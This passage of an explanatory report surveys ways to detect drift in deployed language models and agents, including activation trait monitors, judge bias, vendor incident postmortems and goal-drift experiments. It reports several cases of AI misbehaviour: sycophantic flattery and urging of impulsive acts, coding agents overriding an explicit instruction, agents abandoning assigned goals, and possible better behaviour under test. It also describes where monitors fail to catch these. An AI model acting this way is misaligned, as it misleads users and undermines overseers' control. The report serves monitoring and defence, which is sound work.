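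Measured behaviour also depends on whether testers use the API or the app. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much negative behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the API as in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI offers that API model for evaluating the app's behaviour.

### Reading traits from activations

An operator with white-box access can also look for drift inside the model. Some traits correspond roughly to directions in the space of a model's activations. A persona vector, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is the difference between the average activations for responses that show a trait and for responses that don't. To monitor a trait, the operator measures how far the model has moved in that direction:

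d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

shift = (h_new − h_old) · d

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations with and without the trait, and d is the direction between them, scaled to length 1. The averages h_new and h_old come from running the same neutral prompts through the new and old versions.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to each trait, they gave the original model five system prompts that encouraged the trait and five that discouraged it, each with 30 questions, and compared the activations just before it answered. They then fine-tuned models on harmful and harmless data, saved copies along the way, and ran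 115 neutral prompts through each copy. They trained a statistical model to predict the share of misaligned answers from the shifts along the seven directions, and the monitor raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%.

They tested it on 468 saved copies from unseen training data, 217 of which were actually above 6%. They also built a monitor from a single persona vector for "evil".

| Monitor | Missed | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
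|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| One persona vector, ridge regression | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |

The monitors in the top and bottom rows differ in both the number of traits and the statistical method. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum, while a random forest can learn more complicated patterns. With ridge regression, seven traits did no better overall than one persona vector. Much of the advantage therefore depends on how the monitor combines the readings.

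The monitor is more useful as a low-compute check than as an early warning. Across 24 training runs where the model became misaligned, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed 6% in four runs, at the same saved copy in 16, and later in four. It also needs labelled examples from similar training runs. A random forest that Nghiem and colleagues calibrated on other models missed every dangerous copy of Qwen 2.5 14B, and it still missed 16.4% after they recalibrated it on that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

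Kaplan used their code to read the fine-tuned Qwen's activations before it wrote any reasoning. After 75% harmful training, the power-seeking reading had moved 71% as far as it did after 100%, and so had self-interest measured with reasoning off. The activations therefore showed a change that the ordinary test, with reasoning on, had missed.

They didn't show that the change was harmful, though. Training on correct advice shifted the same reading without making the model's answers more self-interested, and that shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content. Random variation between training runs was also large, up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Someone who sees a reading move needs to compare it with the effect of harmless training, or test the model's behaviour, before concluding that anything is wrong. An operator with only API access can get much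 of the same information by testing with reasoning off, if the provider allows it.

### When a judge's biases cancel

Kaplan argues that the model that scores the answers (the judge) need not be more capable than the model it grades, because mistakes it makes both before and after a change cancel in the comparison. The null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged model, supports part of this argument. As Kaplan explains in the earlier study of answer quality, the two samples are interchangeable, so the expected difference between their scores is zero however biased the judge is. This doesn't guarantee that the judge's mistakes cancel when the model has changed.

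When the model has changed, the result depends on the judge's two error rates. Let θ be the true share of good answers, q₁ the share of good answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it rejects. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the share that the judge passes as

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If q₁ and q₀ are the same for both versions, then

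measured change = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true change

Comparing two judged scores cancels the constant part of the judge's bias, but the measured change is still too small. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers (q₁) and rejects 70% of bad ones (q₀). If the agent's true share of good answers falls from 90% to 80%, the judged share falls from 84% to 78%, so the operator sees a drop of 6 points instead of 10. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct for this by estimating q₁ and q₀ from answers that people have labelled.

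The biases don't cancel if the judge makes different mistakes on the two versions. Fiedler had two judges grade answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. On maths, where the models were almost tied, both judges found a difference of about 4 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Applying the same correction to both models made the biology result worse, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. Corrections based on separate labels for each model mostly did better, and one kind put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

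These models came from different developers, and a judge's errors probably differ less between a model and its fine-tuned copy. But providers also replace one model with a quite different one under the same name, as Together AI did with Mistral-7B. When this happens, the operator should have people label some answers from both versions.

A change in answer length can change a judge's errors. On the prime-number questions, the average length of GPT-4's replies fell from 638 characters in March 2023 to 4 in June. If a judge prefers long answers, such a drop can look like a decline in quality. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that padding swayed stronger judges less easily but still affected them. One of the stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, also changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Randomising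 the order deals with that bias but not with the preference for length.

The judge may also drift, since it is often a model behind an API. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes that the operator have the judge regrade a fixed set of human-labelled answers at regular intervals. Scores on this set move when the judge changes but not when the agent does. An operator who has kept the agent's old replies can also regrade them with the new judge, so that the same judge scores both versions of the agent.

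Judge error is unlikely to explain the 30-point drift in Kaplan's main result. A different judge, grading on a scale from 1 to 7, found a drop of 1.74 points with reasoning off and 0.02 with it on. The original scoring model had trouble with replies that misunderstood the question, but excluding those replies only reduced the drift from 30.4 to 27.5 points.

### What Kaplan's tests leave open

These results may not apply to deployed systems. Kaplan tested two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and most of the training mixtures had only one run each. The drift came from deliberate fine-tuning, not from a provider's update, and it may be more or less hidden when larger models reason.

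Measurements of the unmodified Qwen also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the smallest drift the test could detect. Much of that difference disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that misunderstood the question. Still, a customer who can't choose the server should repeat the null test at different times before trusting a small shift. An operator who tests every day also has to handle an accumulating number of false alarms.

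The questions also looked like test questions, averaging 6 out of 7 when two judges rated how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with customers. Kaplan found no sign of this, since the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed about as much drift as the others. But none of the experiments involved a model that deliberately hides its behaviour.

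All the questions were also in chat form, whereas the airline's agent searches documents and changes bookings. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training on chat prompts made a model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

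## Which real declines in quality went unnoticed, and why?

Companies take much longer to notice that a model's answers are getting worse than to notice that requests are failing, even when they built the model and test every release. On June 16, 2026, about 10% of requests to several of Anthropic's Claude models began to return errors at 17:23 UTC, and by 17:29 the company had posted on its status page that it was investigating (*Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). In August 2025, a bug that affected up to 16% of requests to one Claude model lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix.

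The table lists eight changes with known start and end dates. The dates for the Codex slowdown come from a user, and the rest come from the companies. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Code is Anthropic's.

| Change | Affected | Start | Fix or withdrawal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | GPT-4o users in ChatGPT | April 24, 2025 | April 28 | 4 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
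| Stray characters in Claude's answers | Share not published | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Faulty token selection in Claude | Share not published | August 26, 2025 | September 12 | 17 |
| Slow tools in Codex | Share not published | October 1, 2025 | January 9, 2026 | 100 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | Users who kept the default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning in Claude Code | Sessions left idle for over an hour | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
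| Length limits in Claude Code | Users of three models | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that besides flattering them, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

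The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Offline evaluations, which run fixed sets of questions through a model before release, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and it chose to launch the update.

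A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. The airline would have the same problem if it judged its agent by customer ratings alone, since an agent that wrongly promises refunds would get excellent ratings until customers tried to claim the refunds.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model on Monday. The problem was probably easier to notice than most because the update reached everyone within two days and changed the model's whole manner.

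### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the 30-day bug and two others that overlapped with it. On August 5, 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations, of up to a million tokens. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

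These percentages understate how many people the bug reached. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The misrouting rate also depended on where customers bought access, and on Amazon Bedrock it never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

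The other two bugs affected how the software chose tokens. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The other was in a compiler, the software that translates the model's code into instructions for a chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. An older workaround had hidden this bug until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing the underlying problem was fixed. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

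Anthropic normally checks releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tries them on a small group first. These checks missed the decline, partly because, according to Anthropic, Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a faulty line may run the program, see the error and correct it. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would count this as a success, although the user had to wait longer and pay for more tokens.

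Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't easily distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late in the month. Its privacy controls then slowed the work, because they limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers.

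### Complaints about Codex with no single cause

Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on September 15, 2025. Neither OpenAI's own use of the product nor its main metrics immediately showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written by the Codex lead, describes an investigation that found several small causes rather than one large one.

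Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. A bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Another problem was compaction, in which Codex replaces a long conversation with a summary when it has nearly run out of room. Evaluations showed that performance fell as a session was compacted more times, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Users were also connecting more tools. So some of them may have been right that Codex was getting worse for them, even if the model and the servers had not changed.

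The investigation missed a slowdown that Fitch, a Codex user, traced to a security change in the October 1 release. The change could remove settings that tools on the user's computer need to find the right software libraries. A tool could then find a different library and run much more slowly, without giving a clear error. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. OpenAI had looked into complaints about slowness in October and found no general increase in latency, but measurements of its own servers probably couldn't have revealed a problem on users' computers.

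### Changes outside the model

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces another wave of complaints to three changes in the company's products. The API was unaffected, so the change-detection tests described earlier would not have detected them.

On March 4, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, and it explained the change to users in the product. Anthropic therefore expected the decline but misjudged how much users would mind. After users complained, it made the setting more visible, but most kept the new default. It reversed the decision on April 7.

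The reasoning-deletion bug was harder to find. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to make resuming the session cheaper. Instead, it deleted earlier reasoning at every later turn. The agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so an automated test that runs a task without a break couldn't trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested a public build. Anthropic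 took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

Usage figures were another clue. With reasoning deleted, the system could reuse less of its earlier processing, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. An operator can track the cost per session even if it can't judge the answers.

The last change, made on April 16, was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error. If it ran many evaluations, one drop of that size could be chance, although finding it in both models makes that less likely.

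Codex had quality problems again in September 2026, this time with OpenAI's Astra model. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reports three causes that OpenAI identified with users' help. Skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks) written for earlier models sometimes ran too often or kept Astra from checking its work. An optional experiment with how Codex managed the conversation could make it stop early or reply to old messages, and affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some misconfigured servers measurably reduced quality for a small part of the traffic. OpenAI gave no start dates, so it isn't clear how long these problems went unnoticed.

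### Why the checks missed them, and whether the remedies help

The smaller the share of requests a problem affects, the less it lowers average accuracy and the harder it is to detect. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, overall accuracy falls by only 0.24 percentage points. Detecting that drop 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would take about 250,000 independent answers from before the misrouting began and as many from after. If 16% of requests are misrouted, accuracy falls by 4.8 points, and about 700 answers from each period would be enough. An operator who scored the two groups of servers separately would see the full 30-point difference and need only about 30 answers from each group.

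OpenAI similarly ran evaluations on each type of hardware in October 2025. After its serving bugs, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Those evaluations would at least include the faulty servers, but the calculation suggests that Anthropic also needs to break the results down by server.

Test versions also differed from what customers used. During its 2025 investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users, but promised to keep them there only until it resolved the matter. Anthropic said in April 2026 that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code. This should catch some bugs, but staff may still use the product differently from customers. For instance, they might rarely return to an old session.

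When several changes overlap, their effects are hard to separate because each change affects different users at different times. OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for some users, and planned to remove 80 more. Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model. It also plans to gradually release any change that might reduce quality, after a trial period. With a gradual release, a company can compare users with and without the change during the same week. But OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o made this kind of comparison and still missed the model's sycophancy, because the test didn't measure it.

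OpenAI responded to that failure by adding sycophancy tests, letting volunteers try some updates early, and allowing concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when A/B test results look good. The last change addresses the mistake most directly, because the testers' unease was the only warning before launch. It will probably also delay some harmless updates, because testers can be wrong.

It is hard to tell how well these remedies work. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in September 2025, but the following spring its evaluations initially failed to reproduce the Claude Code problems. OpenAI removed weak hardware in 2025, then found misconfigured servers in 2026. However, the later faults were new, and neither company has published how many others its improved checks caught before release.

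### Complaints as a detection method

Users' complaints helped expose nearly all of these problems, including some that extensive testing had missed. Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making its 2026 fixes possible. These cases don't show that complaints detect more declines than tests do, because the public rarely hears about declines that companies catch before release.

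Complaints are also a noisy signal. Their number rises as a product gains users, even if its quality stays the same. According to Rao and colleagues, a participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, or respond only when they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that users may not report problems if doing so is a burden or they don't know they can.

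OpenAI made complaints more useful by linking each one to its session and the hardware that served it. The airline could do this on a smaller scale by storing the model name, prompt version and reasoning setting with every conversation. It could then compare complaint rates, rather than counts, between versions.

This would work less well for hallucinations. A programmer often discovers that code is wrong by running it, but a passenger who is given a false refund deadline may not find out until the airline rejects the claim, if at all.

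### How well prepared are operators?

Operators who build on these models usually have fewer staff for monitoring and less access. Rao and colleagues describe logs scattered across systems, the cost of tracking performance over long periods, and uncertainty about what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly. Their evidence comes from three workshops and 87 papers, so it shows which difficulties practitioners raise but not how common those difficulties are.

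Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries and found that 62% frequently used AI agents to work out why their systems had broken. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports that 56% couldn't measure the quality of the agents' output. While 85% considered it important to see when a model invents an answer, only 58% said they could reliably catch it.

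Even the 58% may be too high. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% said they could reliably catch invented answers but couldn't measure the quality of their agents' output. The two questions may have covered different systems, which would explain some of the overlap. Splunk also benefits from the impression that companies need better monitoring.

Another survey, by the monitoring company Dynatrace, covered 919 senior leaders involved with AI agents at large enterprises, according to APMdigest's *Enterprises Are Hitting Agentic AI Inflection Point*. Of these, 60% mainly measured agents' success by technical performance, ahead of customer satisfaction and business outcomes, and 44% reviewed communication between agents by hand, which becomes impractical as traffic grows. Smaller companies, which the survey didn't cover, may be less well prepared.

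Better tools would solve only part of the problem. In Splunk's survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation hadn't decided who was responsible for a misbehaving agent. The candidates were the data scientists who built the model, the engineers who run the infrastructure, and the security team.

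## Can a monitor catch an agent's decline over a long session?

An agent can get worse during a session even if nobody changes the model or the software around it, because the model reads the whole conversation before each reply. By turn 50, that text includes 49 of its own replies, the user's corrections and the results of tool calls, all of which affect the probabilities of the next tokens, as a different prompt would. The Claude Code bug of spring 2026 did harm by deleting part of this history, but an agent can also get worse when its history is complete.

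One problem is outdated information. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested agents in dialogues where the user revises the request. Claude Opus 4.7 earned full credit on 59% of tasks when the request never changed and on 18% when the dialogue held the most outdated and distracting information. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 58% to 20%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 63% to 26%. Extra turns that left the final request unchanged lowered scores much less, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

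A model's own earlier replies can also lower its accuracy. In the first of two experiments, Şenol split 48 maths problems into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. Models saw either the full conversation or only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems when it saw only the user's messages and 69% when it also saw its own replies. Mistral-7B's score fell from 35% to 6%, and it tended to keep asking for more information after the user had supplied everything. Llama-4 Scout also did worse with its replies included, but the difference could be due to chance. Including the replies also makes the text longer, so their content may not explain the whole effect.

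A third cause, instructions that compete with the original ones, has its own line of experiments, described below.

### Three tests that no signal passed

In Şenol's second experiment, which used 100-turn dialogues, accuracy collapsed within twenty turns. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 dialogues, and a solver computed the correct answer at every turn. The difficulty stayed constant in 12 dialogues and changed at scheduled turns in the other 18. Even when the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was only 10% to 14% when the models saw the full history, compared with 82% to 86% when they saw a verified summary of the current state.

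An operator doesn't have the correct answers, so Şenol looked for signals that don't need them. Consistency is how often repeated answers to the same question agree. Stability is how similar the reasoning behind those answers is in wording. Coherence is whether consecutive steps of the reasoning avoid contradicting each other. Şenol also ran the detectors on accuracy itself, for comparison, and put the signals through three tests:

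1. **Early collapse.** With the full history, does the monitor notice that accuracy is falling in the first 20 turns?
2. **Imposed drift.** With the state summary, which prevents the collapse, does it notice a scheduled change in difficulty within 33 turns, without raising alarms when difficulty is constant?
3. **Early warning.** Does the signal raise an alarm before accuracy does, and does this hold for more than one model?

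No signal passed any of the three.

A monitor can detect failures accurately but too late to prevent them. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) showed this for a different failure, in which a model starts repeating itself within a single response. The paper tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, at different layers of the model. For one model, the AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the loop as the worst. A rule that only checked whether the response had hit the length limit also had an almost perfect AUROC, although by then it was too late to intervene. An operator who wants to stop a bad session therefore needs to know when a monitor's alarms come, as well as how many failures it catches.

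### Why replies stay consistent while accuracy falls

The table shows average scores for GPT-4o-mini with the full history.

| Signal | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency did fall, but slowly, and mostly after the damage was done. Between turns 6 and 15 it rose while accuracy halved.

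Suppose the airline's agent is keeping track of a passenger's travel vouchers and doesn't account for one expiring at turn 8. Every later total starts from the wrong balance. If the operator asks for the total three times, the agent gives the same wrong number with much the same reasoning, and each step follows from the one before. By then the wrong balance appears several times in the conversation, which makes the model more likely to use it again.

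A monitor that raises an alarm when consistency drops would miss this. A monitor that reacts to changes in either direction might detect the rise in stability, but replies can also become more alike when the agent has settled on the right answer.

Şenol collected the repeated answers needed to measure consistency and stability only for GPT-4o-mini. He also didn't test signals based on token probabilities or on semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

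*Drift No More?* (2025) is more optimistic, reporting that drift over many turns levels off and that targeted interventions lower the level at which it settles. But it measured how far a model's outputs departed from those of a reference model, along with similarity and the scores of an LLM judge. In Şenol's dialogues, similarity between replies rose as accuracy collapsed, so stable similarity is weak evidence that answers are still correct. Both findings may also hold for their own tasks, because an error in a running total carries forward to every later answer, while a lapse in tone need not.

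### No healthy period to learn from

Most drift detectors first build a baseline of normal behavior. Şenol's main monitor averaged each signal over 20 turns and then skipped the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. By then, the agent had been failing for at least 20 turns, so any baseline drawn from that session would mostly describe a failing agent.

Using other sessions as the baseline didn't solve the problem, because those sessions collapsed as well. When the monitor tracked accuracy, most versions had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. When it tracked the other signals, it detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes.

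The monitors still did poorly when the state summary prevented the collapse. One method, CUSUM, adds up small departures from normal until the total passes a threshold. Applied to true accuracy, it detected the change in 6 of 18 dialogues for Llama-3 and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule based on coherence signalled a change in 11 of those dialogues for Llama-3 and 16 for Gemma, but also in 6 and 3 of the 12 where nothing had changed. Şenol later tried a faster CUSUM that used turns 1 to 30 as its baseline. Applied to coherence, it detected the change in 5 to 8 of 18 dialogues per model, usually after accuracy had triggered an alarm.

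A single session also contains little data. Şenol derives the smallest drop that a simple threshold on average accuracy could detect 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

smallest drop = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / √(mW)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the accuracy before and after the change, W is the number of turns averaged, and m is the number of sessions pooled. If accuracy starts at 80% and W is 20, the smallest detectable drop is about 24 percentage points with one session, 10 points with six pooled sessions, and 5 points with 18. Checking at every turn gives more chances for a false alarm, so the threshold has to be stricter, and the smallest detectable drop for one session rises to 38 points.

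The detectors Şenol used were weaker than this. In simulations, they reliably detected a drop within one session only when accuracy fell by about 50 points, but the scheduled changes reduced it by only 10 to 30. The early collapse was about 50 points, so they probably could have detected it if it had followed a healthy period.

Pooling sessions is therefore promising, though an operator would need correct answers for at least some of them to measure accuracy. Comparing turn 30 across this week's sessions with turn 30 across last week's could show that long sessions have become worse, but it would miss a decline that has always happened. To detect that, the airline could occasionally repeat a question in a new conversation containing only the verified facts and check whether the answers match. Şenol suggests this kind of comparison but hasn't tested it.

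Preventing the decline may be easier than detecting it. The airline can keep balances, bookings and deadlines in a database and send a summary of the current values with each request, instead of relying on the transcript. In Şenol's dialogues, this also cut the prompt at the last turn from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. But those summaries came from a solver that was always right, and summaries written by a model would probably do less well.

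It isn't clear how far the collapse extends to newer models. Şenol left out Gemma 4 31B because it answered even the hardest single questions too well for the benchmark's difficulty range, but its performance on single questions doesn't show how it would do after 50 turns.

### Agents that drift from their instructions

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested how an agent behaves when something in the conversation competes with its system prompt. The agent managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. It then received emails and news articles that argued for the other goal but never ordered it to change course. The drift score was how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that the agent invested according to its assigned goal.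 A fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

All four models drifted, with drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instruction was simply to maximise profit. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced the scores. In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue another goal temporarily and then return to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens.

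Agents were more likely to leave old investments in place than to make new ones that conflicted with their goal, so a monitor that checks only what an agent does would miss part of this drift. The airline's agent, for example, might process new refunds correctly but fail to cancel bookings it had made under an earlier instruction.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one long message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour rather than just losing track of a distant instruction. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

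Asking an agent what its goal is takes little effort, but it doesn't seem to be a reliable way to monitor drift. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked agents this at the end of each run, and models that drifted more were also more likely to name the wrong goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer models. Some of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on, usually seemed to identify the right goal but still failed to pursue it effectively.

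An agent can drift because it inherited another model's session. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure alone. They then had each model take over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction, and only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the goal. Most models recovered much better in a simpler simulation of an emergency room, so the effect depends on the task.

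An airline that starts conversations with a cheap model and hands difficult ones to a better model could run into this problem. Changing the instructions during a session can also fail. When Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt partway through, Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old one. Starting a new session after a policy change would be safer.

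Drift can also lead an agent to break a rule for what it takes to be a good reason. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to skip a security check to save time, then placed comments in the code arguing that this was unsafe. GPT-5 mini violated the instruction more and more often, reaching 100% by the ninth task. It rarely drifted the other way, when it was told to prioritise security and the comments argued for speed. Saebo and colleagues could detect violations by searching the code for the name of the security function. Few of the airline's instructions are that easy to check, so researchers have proposed more general signals.

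### Signals tested on real models and dialogues

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) monitored live agents as they used tools. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict each step from the earlier ones, using the text, the actions and, where available, the token probabilities. It adds up the prediction errors and raises an alarm when the total is unusually high. On four of five datasets, it caught 66% to 86% of abrupt changes in the agent's goal. Every monitor of this kind missed slow goal drift, because each step still looked normal given the one before.

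False alarms were common. In one comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 17% of healthy ones. On the same runs, a program that recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. The monitor also needed separate calibration for each deployment. After calibration on a Qwen model, it did no better than chance on Llama 3.1 8B and flagged 75% of healthy runs. When Dubey recalibrated it on Llama, its AUROC was 0.885. An operator whose provider changes the model would therefore need to recalibrate the monitor on new healthy runs before relying on it again.

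Nautilus Compass, a tool for coding agents, takes a different approach. It compares each user prompt with short example sentences, called anchors, which describe either good working habits or known mistakes. An embedding model turns the texts into lists of numbers so that the tool can measure how similar they are. The score is

drift score = (average similarity to the 3 closest good anchors) − (average similarity to the 3 closest bad anchors)

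with some anchors weighted more than others. A low score triggers an alert, which the tool adds to the agent's context.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 on 100 invented prompts. That figure is too optimistic because Wang had reworded some of the prompts the tool got wrong and added them to the bad anchors. The AUROC was 0.84 before this step. The abstract gives 0.83 for prompts from real sessions, but Wang writes in the section on that test that the results are still to come.

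Wang also tested whether the alerts improved behaviour, using 20 risky prompts and six models. The average safety score rose from 0.83 to 0.84, which is within the noise. Resistance to inventing past agreements improved by 0.07, but that result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the four measures tested. A more fundamental problem is that the tool reads only what the user writes, so it would not raise an alert if a passenger politely asked for a voucher balance and the agent gave the wrong one.

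*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes the Intent Drift Score, which combines the meaning, structure and timing of turns across the whole dialogue into one number. That number can't fall as the dialogue continues, so it can't show that an agent has recovered. The score's correlation with human ratings was above 0.82, and it identified drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures of word overlap. Those are weak baselines, since a reply can share few words with a reference text and still be right. A high correlation also doesn't show how often the score would raise false alarms.

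### Signals tested only in simulation

Some of the most specific claims about long sessions come from simulation rather than from running language models. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures, such as how similar an agent's answers remain and how often people have to step in. The paper reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. That number comes from 847 simulated workflows, so it reflects the assumptions Rath built into the simulation and isn't a sound guide to when an operator should restart a session. The paper's limitations section is confusing because it describes data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation periods of up to 18 months.

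Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, proposes monitoring which tools an agent uses. The method, called invariant measurement, records the agent's first 50 steps and never updates that record. It then computes

score = 0.40 × (change in the mix of tools) + 0.35 × (average risk of the tools used) + 0.25 × (change in how far the agent delegates tasks)

and raises an alarm when a smoothed version of the score reaches 0.20. Keeping the record fixed prevents the monitor from gradually accepting new behaviour as normal. In one simulation, a detector that compared the agent with its own recent history peaked at 0.39 and then fell to 0.27 as the shifted behaviour became part of its baseline.

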